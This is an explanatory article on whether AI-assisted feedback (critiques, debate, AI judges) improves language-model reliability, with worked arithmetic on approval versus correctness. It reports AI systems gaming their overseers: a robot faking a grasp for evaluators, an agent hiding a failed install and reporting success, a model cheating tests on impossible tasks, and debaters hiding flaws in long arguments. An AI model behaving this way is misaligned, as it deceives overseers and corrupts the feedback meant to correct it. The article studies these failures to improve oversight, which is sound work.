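# Does AI-assisted feedback make language models more reliable, and how could we tell?

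## What AI-assisted feedback is, and how approval can rise without correctness

AI-assisted feedback is feedback that an AI system helps to give on a language model's outputs. Sometimes the AI system helps a person judge an output, and sometimes it does some of the judging itself. Companies that build language models (the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants) depend on these judgements during training, to make some kinds of answer more likely and others less likely, and after training, to assess how good the answers have become.

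Judging a model's answers gets harder for people as the answers get longer and more technical, and someone who can't tell a sound proof from a flawed one will give poor feedback on mathematics. Researchers are therefore interested in using AI to help the judges. They call this *scalable oversight*, a term for methods that let weaker judges supervise more capable models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, prefers *amplified oversight*, because "scalable" could also just mean handling a large number of outputs. Here, a *rater* is whoever judges an output, usually a person, and a *helper* is the AI system that assists the rater.

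If AI assistance works, raters catch more mistakes, which improves the training signal and makes the model correct more often. But raters may repeat the assistant's mistakes, or the remaining mistakes may be ones that nobody notices. Raters then approve more outputs even though the outputs are no better, so the scores don't reveal the failure. We can calculate the difference with simple arithmetic once we know where the ratings go.

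### From ratings to a trained model

A typical route is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward from its environment, such as points in a game. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) replaced this reward with a person's choices. The person compares two short stretches of behaviour and picks the better one. The program has to learn to produce behaviour the person would pick, while asking as few questions as possible. A neural network learns from the choices to predict what the person will like, and the program uses these predictions as its reward. Google DeepMind (2017) called this network a "reward predictor" and reported that around 900 pieces of feedback were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

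The usual name today is *reward model*. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used one to train GPT-3, its large language model at the time, to follow instructions. OpenAI hired 40 contractors as raters, and the process had three steps.

1. The contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on these, using about 13,000 prompts.
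2. The contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which output a contractor would prefer.
3. The language model answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model gave each answer a score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model so as to raise the scores.

No person rates anything in step 3. The reward model stands in for the contractors, and it has only their past choices to go on. Suppose that raters tend to prefer a confident answer with a false citation to a hesitant answer that is right. The reward model then learns to score the confident answer higher, and step 3 yields more answers like it. A rater's mistake in an opinion survey spoils one data point, whereas a habitual mistake in RLHF becomes something the model trains towards. (Some developers skip the separate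 reward model and train on the comparisons directly, by a method known as direct preference optimisation. They depend on the raters just as much.)

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes an early case of approval without success. Human evaluators watched videos of a robot trying to grasp an object and judged its attempts. The robot learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues, which made the trick easier to see. This gave the evaluators better information without changing the training method, and rater assistance tries to do roughly the same for text.

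Ratings are also used to evaluate the finished model. Ouyang's team evaluated the new model mainly by asking contractors which outputs they preferred. The contractors chose its outputs over those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, which is a measure of approval. The team also tested tasks in which an answer should contain only information from the source text, such as summarization, and found that the new models made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. This result is much more direct evidence about reliability than the preference rate, though it covers a narrower set of tasks.

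### Where AI enters the process

The lightest kind of help is a critique. A model lists possible errors in an output, and the rater reads both before judging the output. *Scalable Oversight* (Bridgers, 2024) describes such a model as helping people spot flaws in AI output. Critiques are appealing because a bug that takes an hour to find may take only a minute to confirm once someone has pointed out the line.

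Other helpers supply material for the decision. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes one that helps raters check whether a sentence from a chatbot is factually accurate. It splits the sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each, picks out quotations from the pages it finds, writes an argument about each claim, and gives a verdict on the claims and on the sentence. The researchers varied which parts of this report raters saw. Some saw only search results and quotations, and others saw the helper's reasoning, its verdict, its confidence as a percentage, or some combination. Raters who see only quotations have to judge the sentence themselves, but they can simply agree with a verdict marked "65% confidence".

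Two models can also debate whether an output is right, with one arguing that it is and the other that it isn't, while the rater acts as the judge. Jain's team tried a one-turn version in which raters saw two complete reports side by side, one arguing for "Accurate" and one for "Inaccurate". In longer versions, the debaters answer each other.

AI systems can replace human raters entirely. In constitutional AI, people write a set of rules and a model does the rating in their place. Many developers now also use one language model to grade another's answers, a practice called *LLM-as-a-judge* (LLM stands for large language model). AI can also replace only some of the human ratings. In what Jain and colleagues call hybridisation, the AI's rating is used when its confidence is high, and people rate the rest.

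AI reviewers can also be used after a model's release. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk by a former OpenAI researcher, lists three ways models can supervise other models: as reward models, in constitutional AI, and as monitors of a deployed model's traffic. A reviewer that comments on a programmer's AI-written code before the code goes live is a kind of monitor.

Critiques, evidence, debates and AI raters can all change a model if someone uses the resulting ratings to train it. A reviewer used after deployment stops or flags some outputs without changing the model, so users may receive fewer wrong answers even though the model produces as many as before. If the company later trains on the reviewer's verdicts, they become feedback too. When a company uses assisted raters only to test a finished model, the assistance affects the score, and so what the company believes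 about the model, but not the model itself or what users receive. A claim that "AI assistance improved reliability" could refer to any of these effects, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

### Correctness, approval and missed errors

Checking whether an output is correct requires a *gold label*, the best available verdict that doesn't come from the raters or the helper under test. The OpenAI researcher's talk describes two usual ways to get one: see what happens, for instance by running a piece of code, or pay people with more expertise than the experiment's raters. Neither is perfect. Jain's team used labels from high-quality human raters and had to decide how to treat sentences that were "Unsupported" or "Disputed", which they counted as inaccurate. Many tasks have no crisp right answer, and the definitions below apply to them only roughly.

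Given gold labels, four rates describe what is going on:

- The *correctness rate* is the share of outputs that are correct by gold label.
- The *approval rate* is the share of outputs that raters accept as correct.
- The *missed-error rate* is the share of wrong outputs that raters accept. Some papers call it the false positive rate.
- The *accepted-error rate* is the number of wrong outputs that raters accept, as a share of all outputs.

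The missed-error rate measures the raters' performance, because it is calculated only from wrong outputs. The accepted-error rate also depends on the model, because raters have fewer mistakes to miss when the model makes fewer.

Every output that raters accept is either correct or wrong. Write $c$ for the correctness rate, $s$ for the share of correct outputs that raters accept, and $m$ for the missed-error rate. The approval rate $a$ is then

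$$a = c \cdot s + (1-c) \cdot m.$$

Approval equals the correct share times the share of correct outputs accepted, plus the wrong share times the missed-error rate. The second term, $(1-c) \cdot m$, is the accepted-error rate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, uses the same identity for AI judges and notes that it also applies to comparisons. When a judge compares two outputs, the rate at which it picks the first follows the same formula, with $c$ as the probability that the first is truly better.

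In an invented example, 60% of a model's outputs are correct at first, and raters accept 90% of the correct outputs and 30% of the wrong ones. Approval is therefore 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.30, or 66%. The model might then stay the same while raters begin to accept 55% of the wrong outputs, or the raters might stay the same while the model improves until 72% of its outputs are correct.

| Invented numbers | Start | Raters miss more | Model improves |
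|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness rate | 60% | 60% | 72% |
| Correct outputs accepted | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Missed-error rate | 30% | 55% | 30% |
| **Approval rate** | **66%** | **76%** | **73.2%** |
| Accepted-error rate | 12% | 22% | 8.4% |
| Wrong share of accepted outputs | 18.2% | 28.9% | 11.5% |

Approval rises more when the raters get worse (10 points) than when the model gets better (7.2 points), so anyone who sees only the approval rates will prefer the change that made the raters worse.

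The identity also shows why real gains look small. It rearranges to $a = m + c(s-m)$, so each extra point of correctness adds $s-m$ points of approval, here 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. A real improvement of twelve points therefore raises approval by only 7.2. (Statisticians call $s-m$ Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness.) If the missed-error rate rises to 55%, the index drops to 0.35, and the same improvement adds only 4.2 points. The higher missed-error rate thus inflates approval and also makes it less sensitive to changes in correctness. Correctness could even fall from 60% to about 31% as the missed-error rate rose to 55%, and approval would still be 66%.

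The bottom row of the table matters most for a reviewer that filters outputs after release. With the starting numbers, 66 of every 100 outputs get through and 54 of those are correct, so about 82% of what users see is correct, compared with 60% of what the model produces. The reviewer also holds back 6 correct outputs. These are *false alarms*, which are correct outputs, or correct parts of outputs, that a rater or helper reports as flawed. If the reviewer's missed-error rate rises to 55%, more outputs get through and users complain less about blocked answers, but only 71% of what they receive is correct.

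### Working back from approval to correctness

Someone who knows $s$ and $m$ can solve the identity for correctness:

$$c = \frac{a-m}{s-m}.$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction for AI judges. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Its approval rate is higher than correctness when correctness is below 75% and lower when correctness is above 75%, so uncorrected scores make weak models look better than they are and strong models look worse. Estimating $s$ and $m$ requires a sample of outputs with both a gold label and the judge's verdict. In one of their calculations, with these error rates and an approval rate of 30%,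 about 200 such examples are enough to estimate correctness with an interval ten percentage points wide.

This correction works only if $s$ and $m$ match the current conditions. In the invented example, the raters' missed-error rate rose to 55%. If the company still uses the 30% it measured before, it will see 76% approval, calculate (0.76 − 0.30) / 0.60, and conclude that 76.7% of outputs are correct, when the true figure is still 60%. This is worse than making no correction, because the estimate now looks careful. Both AI assistance and training a model on the raters' verdicts can change $s$ and $m$. Such training may teach the model to produce the errors that the raters tend to miss.

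Fiedler measured these distortions with real judges. He had two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answer multiple-choice questions from a standard test, MMLU-Pro, and asked larger models to judge their reasoning with the final answer removed. On law questions, Gemma was correct 33.4% of the time, but the judge Mistral Large approved 72.3% of its answers. Mistral Large rejected little more than a quarter of Gemma's wrong answers, so its approval was almost no evidence that a law answer was correct.

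The biology scores went wrong in a different way. Gemma was more accurate, with 76.6% of its answers correct against 71.8% for Qwen, yet Mistral Large approved 69.9% of Gemma's answers and 82.6% of Qwen's. The judge missed errors at fairly similar rates for both models, and the difference came mostly from correct answers, of which it accepted nearly 99% for Qwen and only about 75% for Gemma. When Fiedler corrected both scores with error rates measured on Qwen alone, Gemma went from 13 points behind to 33 points behind. Its true accuracy was about 5 points higher than Qwen's.

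The judges had to say whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, but the gold label records only whether the final letter was right, which casts some doubt on these figures. Some of the "correct" answers that Mistral Large rejected may have been lucky guesses with bad reasoning, and rejecting those isn't obviously a mistake. This might explain part of the biology result, but it doesn't explain the law result, where the judge accepted reasoning that led to wrong answers. Both results support Fiedler's advice to measure a judge's error rates separately for each model being compared. The same advice should hold for assisted human raters, whose error rates one would want to measure both with and without the help.

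### A wrong output and a wrong helper

Both outputs and helpers can be wrong, and people often confuse the two. The helper is wrong when its verdict disagrees with the gold label, either by passing a wrong output or by flagging a correct one as wrong. The missed-error rate is calculated over items where the output is wrong. The *correction rate* is the share of items the assisted rater gets right among those where the helper is wrong.

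The correction rate matters because it measures what the person still contributes. A rater who simply copies the helper will be right whenever the helper is, so a rater can add something only when the helper is wrong. Bridgers warned that an experiment may show a promising rise in overall accuracy even though raters did worse than they would have alone on the items the helper got wrong.

In another invented example, the helper is right on 65% of items. Without help, raters are right on 75% of the items the helper gets right and 37% of the items it gets wrong, or 61.7% overall. With help, they are right on 86% and 22% of those items, respectively, or 63.6% overall.

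Accuracy has gone up by almost two points, but raters do worse on the 35 items in every hundred where the helper is wrong. They get about 8 of those right, down from about 13 without help. This is *over-reliance*, which means that raters follow the helper when it is wrong and so do worse on those items than they would unaided.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) report an example of this pattern in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, which collected judgements on 3,957 items from safety-related tasks and took the most common answer of three raters on each. With one form of help, in which a model split the task into parts and filled in the answers it was confident about, overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but accuracy on items the model got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The records don't establish that raters were split randomly between the assisted and unassisted groups,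 so some of the difference could come from who took part. Still, that alone can't easily explain a 14-point fall on items the model got wrong alongside a rise on the others.

When accuracy rises and the correction rate falls, approval can move either way, depending on which kind of mistake the helper makes. Suppose that 60 of 100 outputs are correct, and that the raters' accuracy depends only on whether the helper is right, with the same percentages as before. At one extreme, all 35 of the helper's mistakes are wrong outputs that it passes. At the other, they are all correct outputs that it flags.

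| Invented numbers, without help → with help | Helper passes wrong outputs | Helper flags correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rater accuracy | 61.7% → 63.6% | 61.7% → 63.6% |
| Correction rate | 37% → 22% | 37% → 22% |
| Missed-error rate | 58% → 70% | 25% → 14% |
| Approval rate | 68.3% → 79.6% | 41.7% → 34.8% |

Overall accuracy and correction rates are the same in both columns. In the left column, the help lets more errors into the training data and makes the model look better, while in the right column it keeps errors out but also discards many correct outputs and makes the model look worse. Real helpers fall between these extremes, so an experiment has to report raters' errors separately for correct and wrong outputs, and for items where the helper is right and where it is wrong.

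### What to compare assisted raters with

The obvious comparison is between assisted and *unassisted raters* on the same items. It shows whether the help changed anything. In the worked example, assisted raters score higher, 63.6% to 61.7%.

This result looks worse when compared with *the helper alone*. The helper's verdicts are right on 65% of items, so the company would have got better ratings by leaving the people out. The numbers in this example are invented, but the AI rater also beat people in Jain's fact-checking study, scoring 87.7% on the full set of sentences against 75.1% for individual unassisted people. A helper that is much better than the raters can make them much more accurate without the combination ever matching the helper alone.

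Another baseline is *simple deference*, which means doing whatever the displayed help suggests, such as adopting the verdict on the screen or rejecting the output if the critique reports a serious flaw. If the helper shows its best verdict on every item, deference and the helper alone get the same score. In practice the scores can differ. Shi's team scored the model alone on separate answers, not on the advice raters saw, and for two of the datasets the model had web search when it worked alone but not when it assisted. A rater in such a study might score lower than the helper alone simply because the advice was worse than the helper's best work. Comparing the rater with deference to the displayed advice is therefore a fairer test of the rater's contribution.

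Assisted raters might also be deferring to the helper. Suppose the invented raters copy its answer without looking on 42% of items and judge the other 58% exactly as they would have alone. They would score 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.75, or 85.5%, on items where the helper is right, and 0.58 × 0.37, or 21.5%, on items where it is wrong. These scores nearly match the 86% and 22% in the worked example, so the whole gain could come from raters who copied the helper on about two items in five and learned nothing from its help on any item. Random copying like this raises raters' accuracy whenever the helper is more accurate than they are, and it will look like a success in any study that compares assisted raters only with unassisted ones.

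In a better result, raters would use the help where it is right, reaching 86% accuracy there, and keep their old correction rate of 37% where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy would then be 68.9%, above the 61.7% of people alone and the 65% of the helper alone. Researchers call this *complementarity*, when a combination of human and AI is more accurate than either alone. Raters can't achieve it by copying the helper on blindly chosen items, however often they copy, because their score will then fall between the helper's score and that of people alone.

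## Theoretical arguments for and against expecting a real gain

People can often check things they couldn't have produced. Few people can solve a hard sudoku in five minutes, but almost anyone can check a finished grid. RLHF already relies on this, because raters judge answers they couldn't have written. AI assistance applies the same idea to criticism of those answers, since a rater who can't judge an answer may still be able to judge a helper's claim about one flaw in it.

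In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models at OpenAI to write such critiques. One of their practice tasks was adding two six-digit numbers, where a critique names a wrong digit and gives the right one. Suppose a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629. Without help, the rater has to redo the sum. Given a critique that the sixth digit from the right should be 4, the rater only has to check that nothing carries into that column and that 5 + 9 is 14.

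The argument works only if judging the help is easier than judging the output. Saunders and colleagues call this a key assumption, and they chose their synthetic tasks, such as addition, partly because it holds there. The assumption is much less obvious for other tasks. If a helper claims that a contract clause is unenforceable, a rater without legal training may find the claim as hard to judge as the contract.

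### The analogy with complexity theory

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much computation they need, has a precise version of the idea that checking an answer is easier than finding one. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding the proof would take far longer. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P, but nobody has proved it.

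In the analogy, the rater is a polynomial-time computer and the AI has unlimited computing power. $H$ is the rater's verdict on a question $q$, $\exists x$ means "there is an $x$" and $\forall y$ means "for every $y$".

| Kind of training | What the person does | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating human answers | Produces the answer | $H(q)$ | P |
| Feedback on answers | Checks an answer $x$ | $\exists x\, H(q,x)$ | NP |
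| Feedback with critiques | Checks $x$ in the light of a critique $y$ | $\exists x\, \forall y\, H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$ |
| Debate | Judges a series of claims and replies | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | PSPACE |

In the third row, an answer is good if no critique exists that the rater would recognise as valid. Each row covers at least as many problems as the one above it, and computer scientists expect it to cover more. By this analogy, critiques let the same rater supervise harder tasks.

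Saunders and colleagues give an example of how AI-assisted feedback could produce a real gain. Suppose a kind of security hole is common in code but nobody has discovered it. Ordinary ratings can't teach a model to avoid it, because every rater approves the faulty code. A critique model might point to the hole, and a rater might be able to confirm it once they know where to look. The training signal would then contain information that no unaided rater had.

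For AI-assisted feedback to work, the helping model has to explain flaws as well as detect them. Most people can tell a cat from a dog but would struggle to explain why a photo isn't of a dog. In an appendix they mark as highly speculative, Saunders and colleagues worry about a model that can write good answers but can't always explain what is wrong with worse ones. Training against its critiques would then favour answers that only look good. When they compared their models' ability to detect flaws with their ability to explain them, they found no clear sign that the gap narrowed as the models grew. The gap may have changed since those 2022 models, but the argument for a gain holds only if it is small in the helping model.

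### Debate

A critique can be wrong, and a rater may need help to see that. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed letting two models argue until the remaining point is simple enough for a person to judge. Each model chooses its own answer, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, the best strategy for both models is to tell the truth.

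A short debate could settle a question that would take the judge a long time to answer directly, such as how many primes there are below a million. The correct count is 78,498. Suppose Alice, one debater, claims it is 78,500. She must also say how many primes lie in each half of the range, and since the two counts have to add up to her total, at least one of them is false. Bob, her opponent, picks a half with a false count, Alice splits that half again, and so on. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and Alice loses when the judge checks whether it is prime, without having to count the rest.

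Irving and colleagues prove that, for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate gives the right answer. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, such as finding perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. By this result, a weak judge could supervise far stronger debaters.

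Optimal play may need unlimited computing power, though, and the theorem applies when the judge can be chosen to suit the problem, whereas companies have to use the raters they can hire. Irving and colleagues stress that the result is an analogy and give several reasons why human judges might fall short. People tend to rate arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, so Bob may lose by relying on a true premise that the judge rejects. A debate also follows a single line of argument, whereas many judgements depend on weighing several pieces of evidence together. The debaters can argue over a summary of the evidence instead, which works if the weights of the pieces can simply be added together, but Irving and colleagues don't know whether it works in general. Experiments with human judges are needed to find out whether people judge well enough.

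### Arguments too long to refute

Bob wins the debate about primes because he knows which half is false. But he might have good reason to think the total is wrong without knowing where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in *Debate update* when they had people debate physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to find, even though both sides knew the conclusion was false. Barnes and Christiano call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

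Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two unknown primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this picks some value $X$ and claims that the number has no prime factor below $X$ and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater can't reliably tell which. Someone who could do so for every choice of $X$ could find the factors, and nobody can do that.

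Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge for long, since the judge could learn that factoring is hard and stop trusting arguments of this form. They worried more about the physics arguments. To build one, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it's wrong, argues for it, and repeats. After many rounds, the debater will usually have collected several plausible false claims, which is enough to support almost anything.

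A dishonest argument in a debate can be hard to tell from an honest one if almost all of its steps are right. If a 1,000-step argument contains one bad step and the judge checks 20 steps at random, the judge will find nothing wrong 98% of the time. Checking most of the steps would usually find the error, but then the debate saves the judge little effort. A judge who trusts long arguments will miss errors, and one who distrusts them will reject correct answers that only a long argument can support.

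The PSPACE theorem doesn't help here because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters are limited, a judge can essentially trust only what the debaters have enough computing power to verify. They think this is a serious loss because experts are often justified in being 90% sure of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

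### A debate about probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low and picks a subclaim for the next round. Her reward for each inconsistency she correctly predicts is proportional to its size. The last round compares Bob's estimate with a human judgement.

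Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims and knows that one is false, but neither player can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, he will be off by about 1 point, so Alice gains almost nothing from an argument whose flaw she can't locate.

The main theorem expresses this as two bounds on Alice's expected payoff, $V$. Here $d$ is the depth of the argument, $\rho$ measures how fragile the argument is, and $\eta$ is an error that Bob can reduce by computing more.

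$$V_{\text{honest}} \ge \frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}, \qquad V_{\text{any}} \le \frac{P(\text{Alice's answer is correct})}{\rho^{\,d+1}} + \eta$$

An honest Alice can guarantee the payoff on the left, whatever Bob does. With Bob playing well, the bound on the right holds for any Alice, so she can earn nearly as much as an honest player only if her answers are nearly always correct. A second theorem concludes that at equilibrium she answers correctly on more than $1-5\varepsilon$ of questions, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number chosen in advance. For this conclusion several conditions have to hold:

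- Alice must be able to answer every subclaim in the breakdown correctly, except on a small share of questions.
- The breakdown must be stable. If each sub-answer has at most a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability $\rho\epsilon$ of changing, even if the mistakes are correlated in the worst possible way.
- The human verdict at the end counts as the truth.
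- Bob must have computing power comparable to Alice's, plus an overhead. The overhead includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is about a billion for ten, so arguments have to branch into only a few subclaims at a time.
- Training must reach the equilibrium, in which Alice settles on a strategy and Bob responds to it.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with a claim that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of the studies do, a quarter of those would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, which gives $\rho = 4$. By the same definition, a proof whose ten steps must all hold has $\rho = 10$. At depth three, the honest payoff is then at least 1/256 for the drug claim but only 1/10,000 for the proof. Bob's errors have to be smaller than this payoff, and his work grows with the square of the precision he needs. (The first version of the paper had an error in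 the main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of the authors found and fixed it, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.)

The protocol rejects a correct answer if Alice can't find a stable argument for it. Incorrect answers still lose on average, whether or not their arguments are stable. The protocol thus addresses Barnes and Christiano's objection by accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed errors. This may be a good exchange for a filter that protects users. The drawback is greater during training, because the model gets no credit for correct answers that it can't defend with a stable argument. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

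### When raters see only part of what happened

A debate judge can look at whatever the debaters point to. People who rate AI agents may see much less, such as a final report and a few lines of a log. Suppose a coding agent fails to install a package. It can leave the error message in the log, or suppress the message and report success. If the rater sees only the log and the report, the second option looks better. More time or expertise won't help the rater, because neither the log nor the report contains evidence of the failure.

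The approval identity from the previous section shows what training does in such a case. Rearranged, it is

$$a - c = (1-c)\cdot m - c\cdot(1-s).$$

The approval rate exceeds the correctness rate by the accepted-error rate minus the share of all outputs that are correct but rejected. If a model is already as correct as it can be and is then trained for approval instead, any rise in approval widens this gap, because correctness can't rise with it. Raters must then be accepting more errors, rejecting fewer correct outputs, or both.

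Accepting more errors is bad, but rejecting fewer correct outputs can be fine, for instance if the model learns to document its work. Documentation does harm when it replaces the work, as when an agent adds reassuring log messages instead of writing a test.

A helper that reads only the same short log has the same problem as the rater, however capable it is. If it can read every command the agent ran, it can quote the one that suppressed the error. Irving and colleagues make a similar point about debate, which works only if the judge is shown genuine evidence. Two models can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. A developer could also try to correct for what raters infer from a partial view, but this would require an accurate model of the raters' beliefs, and several goals might still fit the same ratings.

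### Helpers with the same blind spots

Companies often build the helper from the same model that it checks, or from a closely related one. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model both to write answers and to criticise them, so that its critiques could point out any mistake it was able to recognise. But if the model has learned something false, it may repeat the falsehood in an answer and then miss it when criticising that answer.

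How much an AI helper improves on human raters alone depends on how far their errors overlap. Suppose raters miss 30% of wrong outputs, the helper misses 20%, and raters reject everything either of them catches. If their misses are independent, only 6% of wrong outputs get through. If the raters also miss everything the helper misses, 20% get through. The helper's own test score is the same in both cases. Adding two more helpers with the same miss rate would reduce the 6% to 0.24% if all the misses were independent, but would change nothing if the new helpers were copies of the first.

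This is in tension with the prover-estimator theorem, in which Bob is close to Alice in ability and can even use her strategy to build his own. Similarity makes it harder for Alice to exploit something that Bob can't see, but it doesn't help with errors they share. A helper from a different developer might catch more of those errors but also be easier to mislead about what the trained model has learned. Which matters more depends on whether the dangerous errors are ones the model could recognise or ones it repeats without being able to recognise them.

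Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, apply these worries to plans for having AI agents do the research that shows whether the next AI system is safe. They expect agents to share more errors than people do, because agents share weights, training data and sometimes a reward model. They also expect some mistakes that no person would make and that reviewers therefore don't look for. Even if every result is sound, someone still has to combine them into one verdict.

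Combining the results of several checks can be badly misleading if the checks share an assumption. Suppose ten checks each have a 30% chance of passing a flawed system. If they are independent, all ten will pass it about six times in a million. But if they share an assumption that fails one time in twenty, and every check passes the system when that assumption fails, the chance that all ten pass it is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues, including Irving, who co-wrote both debate papers, argue that existing methods, including debate, can't yet recombine correlated evidence of this kind. The prover-estimator protocol lets Bob state correlations between subclaims, but honest arguments have to survive the worst possible correlation, so a case that is convincing only because its evidence is independent may not qualify as stable.

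*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* presents an argument but doesn't measure how often assisted reviewers miss shared errors. It cites some figures on current models, such as Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. Bowkis and colleagues add that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so the figures show that models produce misleading work under pressure but don't show that reviewers can't spot it.

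A growing gap in ability makes all this harder. A company training its strongest model has no equally strong helper that it already trusts, so it must use a weaker one or the new model itself. Bowkis and colleagues discuss plans that proceed in small steps, in which each generation of AI helps check the next. Smaller steps should be easier to check, but more of them are needed. If each check works 95% of the time and failures are independent, all ten checks in a ten-step plan work about 60% of the time. Ten small steps would then be safer than one large step only if the large step had less than about a 60% chance of working.

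### Fewer errors that are harder to notice

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that training on human approval shifts a model's mistakes toward the kinds reviewers are least likely to catch. That is probably right, but it doesn't by itself mean that more mistakes reach users.

In a hypothetical set of 100 outputs, 40 are wrong. Raters can see the error in 30 of these but not in the other 10. We assume for simplicity that they reject every output with a visible error and accept the rest. Training then removes 27 of the 30 visible errors. With *selection*, correct outputs replace all 27. With *substitution*, correct outputs replace 12 and new invisible errors replace the other 15.

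| Invented numbers, per 100 outputs | Before training | Selection | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 60 | 87 | 72 |
| Visible errors | 30 | 3 | 3 |
| Invisible errors, all accepted | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| Missed-error rate | 25% | 77% | 89% |
| **Approval rate** | **70%** | **97%** | **97%** |
| Wrong share of accepted outputs | 14% | 10% | 26% |

Under selection, errors fall from 40 to 13, and the outputs that raters accept become more reliable. The missed-error rate still triples, but only because the easy errors are gone. The raters are no worse at finding errors, and they miss no new ones. There can therefore be a large real gain even when a study finds that the remaining errors are harder to notice.

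Substitution also raises correctness, from 60% to 72%, so a company that measured only correctness would report an improvement. But accepted errors rise from 10 to 25, so someone who relies on approved outputs now gets a wrong one about a quarter of the time, up from one time in seven. The approval rate is 97% in both cases, so it doesn't distinguish them.

Let $\theta$ be the share of the 27 removed errors that are replaced by invisible ones. Correct outputs rise by $27(1-\theta)$ and accepted errors rise by $27\theta$. Selection has $\theta = 0$ and substitution has $\theta \approx 0.56$. When $\theta$ is strictly between 0 and 1, both counts rise, so training improves correctness but also increases the number of accepted errors.

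A good helper makes some invisible errors visible before training begins. Suppose it does this for 6 of the 10 invisible errors, and training still removes nine in ten visible errors. With $\theta = 0$, 7.6 outputs in 100 end up wrong, compared with 13 without the helper. With $\theta \approx 0.56$, 22 invisible errors remain, compared with 25. The gain is smaller because training creates most of these errors, and the helper can't see them either.

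Raters approve both correct outputs and errors they can't see, so the reward doesn't favor either. The model presumably drifts towards whichever is easier to learn. That may well be the correct answer on a task the model can almost do, but a convincing mistake may be the only way to score higher on a task it can't do at all. None of the theorems gives a value for $\theta$, which will differ between models, tasks and groups of raters. Estimating it requires gold labels for outputs from before and after training, including outputs that raters approved.

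## Experiments that count how many flaws raters find

The case for a real gain assumes that people can use a critique once they have one. To test this directly, researchers give people flawed outputs and count how many flaws they find with and without a model's suggestions. This work began with Saunders and colleagues in 2022. Later experiments use harder tasks and stronger models, but most still measure how many flaws people find rather than how accurate their final ratings are.

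### Critiques of summaries

The task was to summarize one aspect of a text. In one example, a story about a king turns out to take place in the video game Minecraft. When asked about the setting, the model described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the answer should mention the video game.

OpenAI had contractors read model-written summaries and write critiques, each describing one flaw. The critic learned to imitate about 15,000 of these critiques. It also learned to predict whether a contractor would find a critique helpful, so it could rank the ones it wrote. Because Saunders and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, they thought the critic was unlikely to write a critique that no contractor would have written.

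In the main experiment, contractors listed as many different flaws in a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, ranked by predicted helpfulness, and could adopt one by clicking a button. The assisted contractors found about 50% more flaws.

Much of this increase came from contractors adopting the model's suggestions, which made up most of the flaws that assisted contractors reported. They edited only 15% of the suggestions they adopted. In an earlier trial, raters reported 0.74 flaws per summary without help, 1.06 with four suggestions and 1.31 with eight. The count would rise this way if the model pointed out real flaws, but also if people asked to list flaws accepted whatever suggestions they saw.

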